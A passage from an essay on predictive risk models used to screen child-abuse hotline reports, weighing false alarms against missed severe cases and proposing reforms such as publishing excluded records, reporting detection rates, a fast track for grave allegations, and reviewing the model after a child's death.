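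Families who are wrongly flagged also have an objection. Leslie and colleagues warn that false alarms can traumatise children and parents and use up services' scarce resources. In the invented county, 100 more places would find about 0.8 more severe cases, so finding one more case would mean giving priority to about 125 more families.

Lowering the threshold for flagging a family means the model misses fewer children but wrongly flags more families. Leslie and colleagues treat the balance between these errors as a value judgement. They want practitioners and families to help make it, and staff to know what the developers chose and how often the model makes each kind of error.

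Public records contain far more about poor families than about wealthy ones. Leslie and colleagues warn that a model trained on these records can draw more poor families into the system while missing wealthier children who are in just as much danger. Better data could sometimes help both groups.

I think it is reasonable to judge severe cases separately. A model should find at least as many of them as staff do without it, for a similar burden on families, before average gains count in its favour. Few agencies could prove that their model meets this standard, because the difference between finding 5 and finding 8 of 20 severe cases could easily be luck. Villumsen and colleagues planned a randomised trial of the Danish model but never ran it because of legal problems. The Colorado trial had encouraging results for the worst-off children but was too small to measure effects on deaths. That uncertainty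 doesn't justify assuming that the hotline is safer without a model, since nobody has shown that either.

### Publishing what was left out

The cheapest reform would be for agencies to publish a short list of the cases their developers excluded. For the invented county, it might look like this:

| Reason for exclusion | Records removed | Deaths and critical injuries among them |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate report | 640 | 1 |
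| Impossible age or date | 85 | 2 |
| Child died, so removal could not follow | 38 | 38 |
| Harm score more than three standard deviations above the mean | 61 | 61 |

A reader with no training in statistics would see the problem in the last two rows. The list wouldn't reveal the formula, so a vendor would have little reason to call the list a trade secret. An agency could require it in the contract, as Leslie and colleagues suggest for other information about how suppliers maintain their models. Very small counts might identify a family, but a state could reduce that risk by combining several counties or years.

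Publishing the list doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Villumsen and colleagues cite a general criticism of ethical frameworks, that companies can reduce them to rules they satisfy with simple measures. A list of exclusions could likewise become a form that nobody reads, so someone outside the development team should have to approve any exclusion of a death.

### Reporting how many severe cases the model finds

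Agencies should also publish the share of deaths and critical injuries that occurred in families their model flagged. Hall suggests that the field may need a uniform reporting protocol, and this figure belongs in it. The Hello Baby paper gives only a ratio of rates, so a reader has to calculate that the top group contained about 21 of the 93 deaths and near-deaths.

The figure needs the number of flagged families beside it, because an agency could find every severe case by flagging every family. It also needs an uncertainty interval, a comparison with a simple rule, and a separate count of deaths in families that nobody had reported.

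### A separate route for grave allegations

Some allegations are serious enough that staff should investigate them whatever the model's score. Colorado law already requires this for some reports. In the earlier example of babies with unexplained bruises, reserving 60 of the county's 500 places for such reports raised the number of severe cases found from 8 to 13 or 14. Of the four proposals, this one is most likely to protect children directly, because it uses information the model doesn't have.

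The list of grave allegations has to stay short. If it grew to cover 500 reports a year, those reports would fill every place and leave none for cases chosen by the score. The list will probably tend to grow, because after each death someone will want to add the allegation from that case. Once a year, the county could count the severe cases found through each allegation on the list and remove any allegation that had led to none over several years.

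This route wouldn't have helped the boy at the start of this section, because a baby crying at night is far too common to put on the list. The most useful rule for a report like that might be to bar staff from dismissing it on the basis of a low score when the family has no history.

### Reviewing the model after a death

Many places already review children's deaths from abuse, so including the model in the review would take little extra work. The reviewers should first check whether the county calculated the score correctly from complete records. In Illinois, that check would have exposed the faults in two children's files without any statistical analysis. They should then find out what the screener saw, what the screener believed the score meant, and whether the developers had excluded similar cases.

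The county shouldn't refit the model to flag the child who died without checking how the change affects other children. Moving one family into the top 500 moves another out, so a change that would have flagged this child may make the model miss two severe cases next year that it would otherwise have caught. The county should test any change on all its severe cases from several years, including some it didn't use to design the change.

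One missed death is also weak evidence of whether the model is working as expected. A model that finds 40% of severe cases will miss about 12 of the county's 20 each year. If the 40% rate is accurate, the county would find three or fewer of the 20 in only about 1.6% of years. A year that bad would be a good reason to stop using the score until someone has found out what went wrong.
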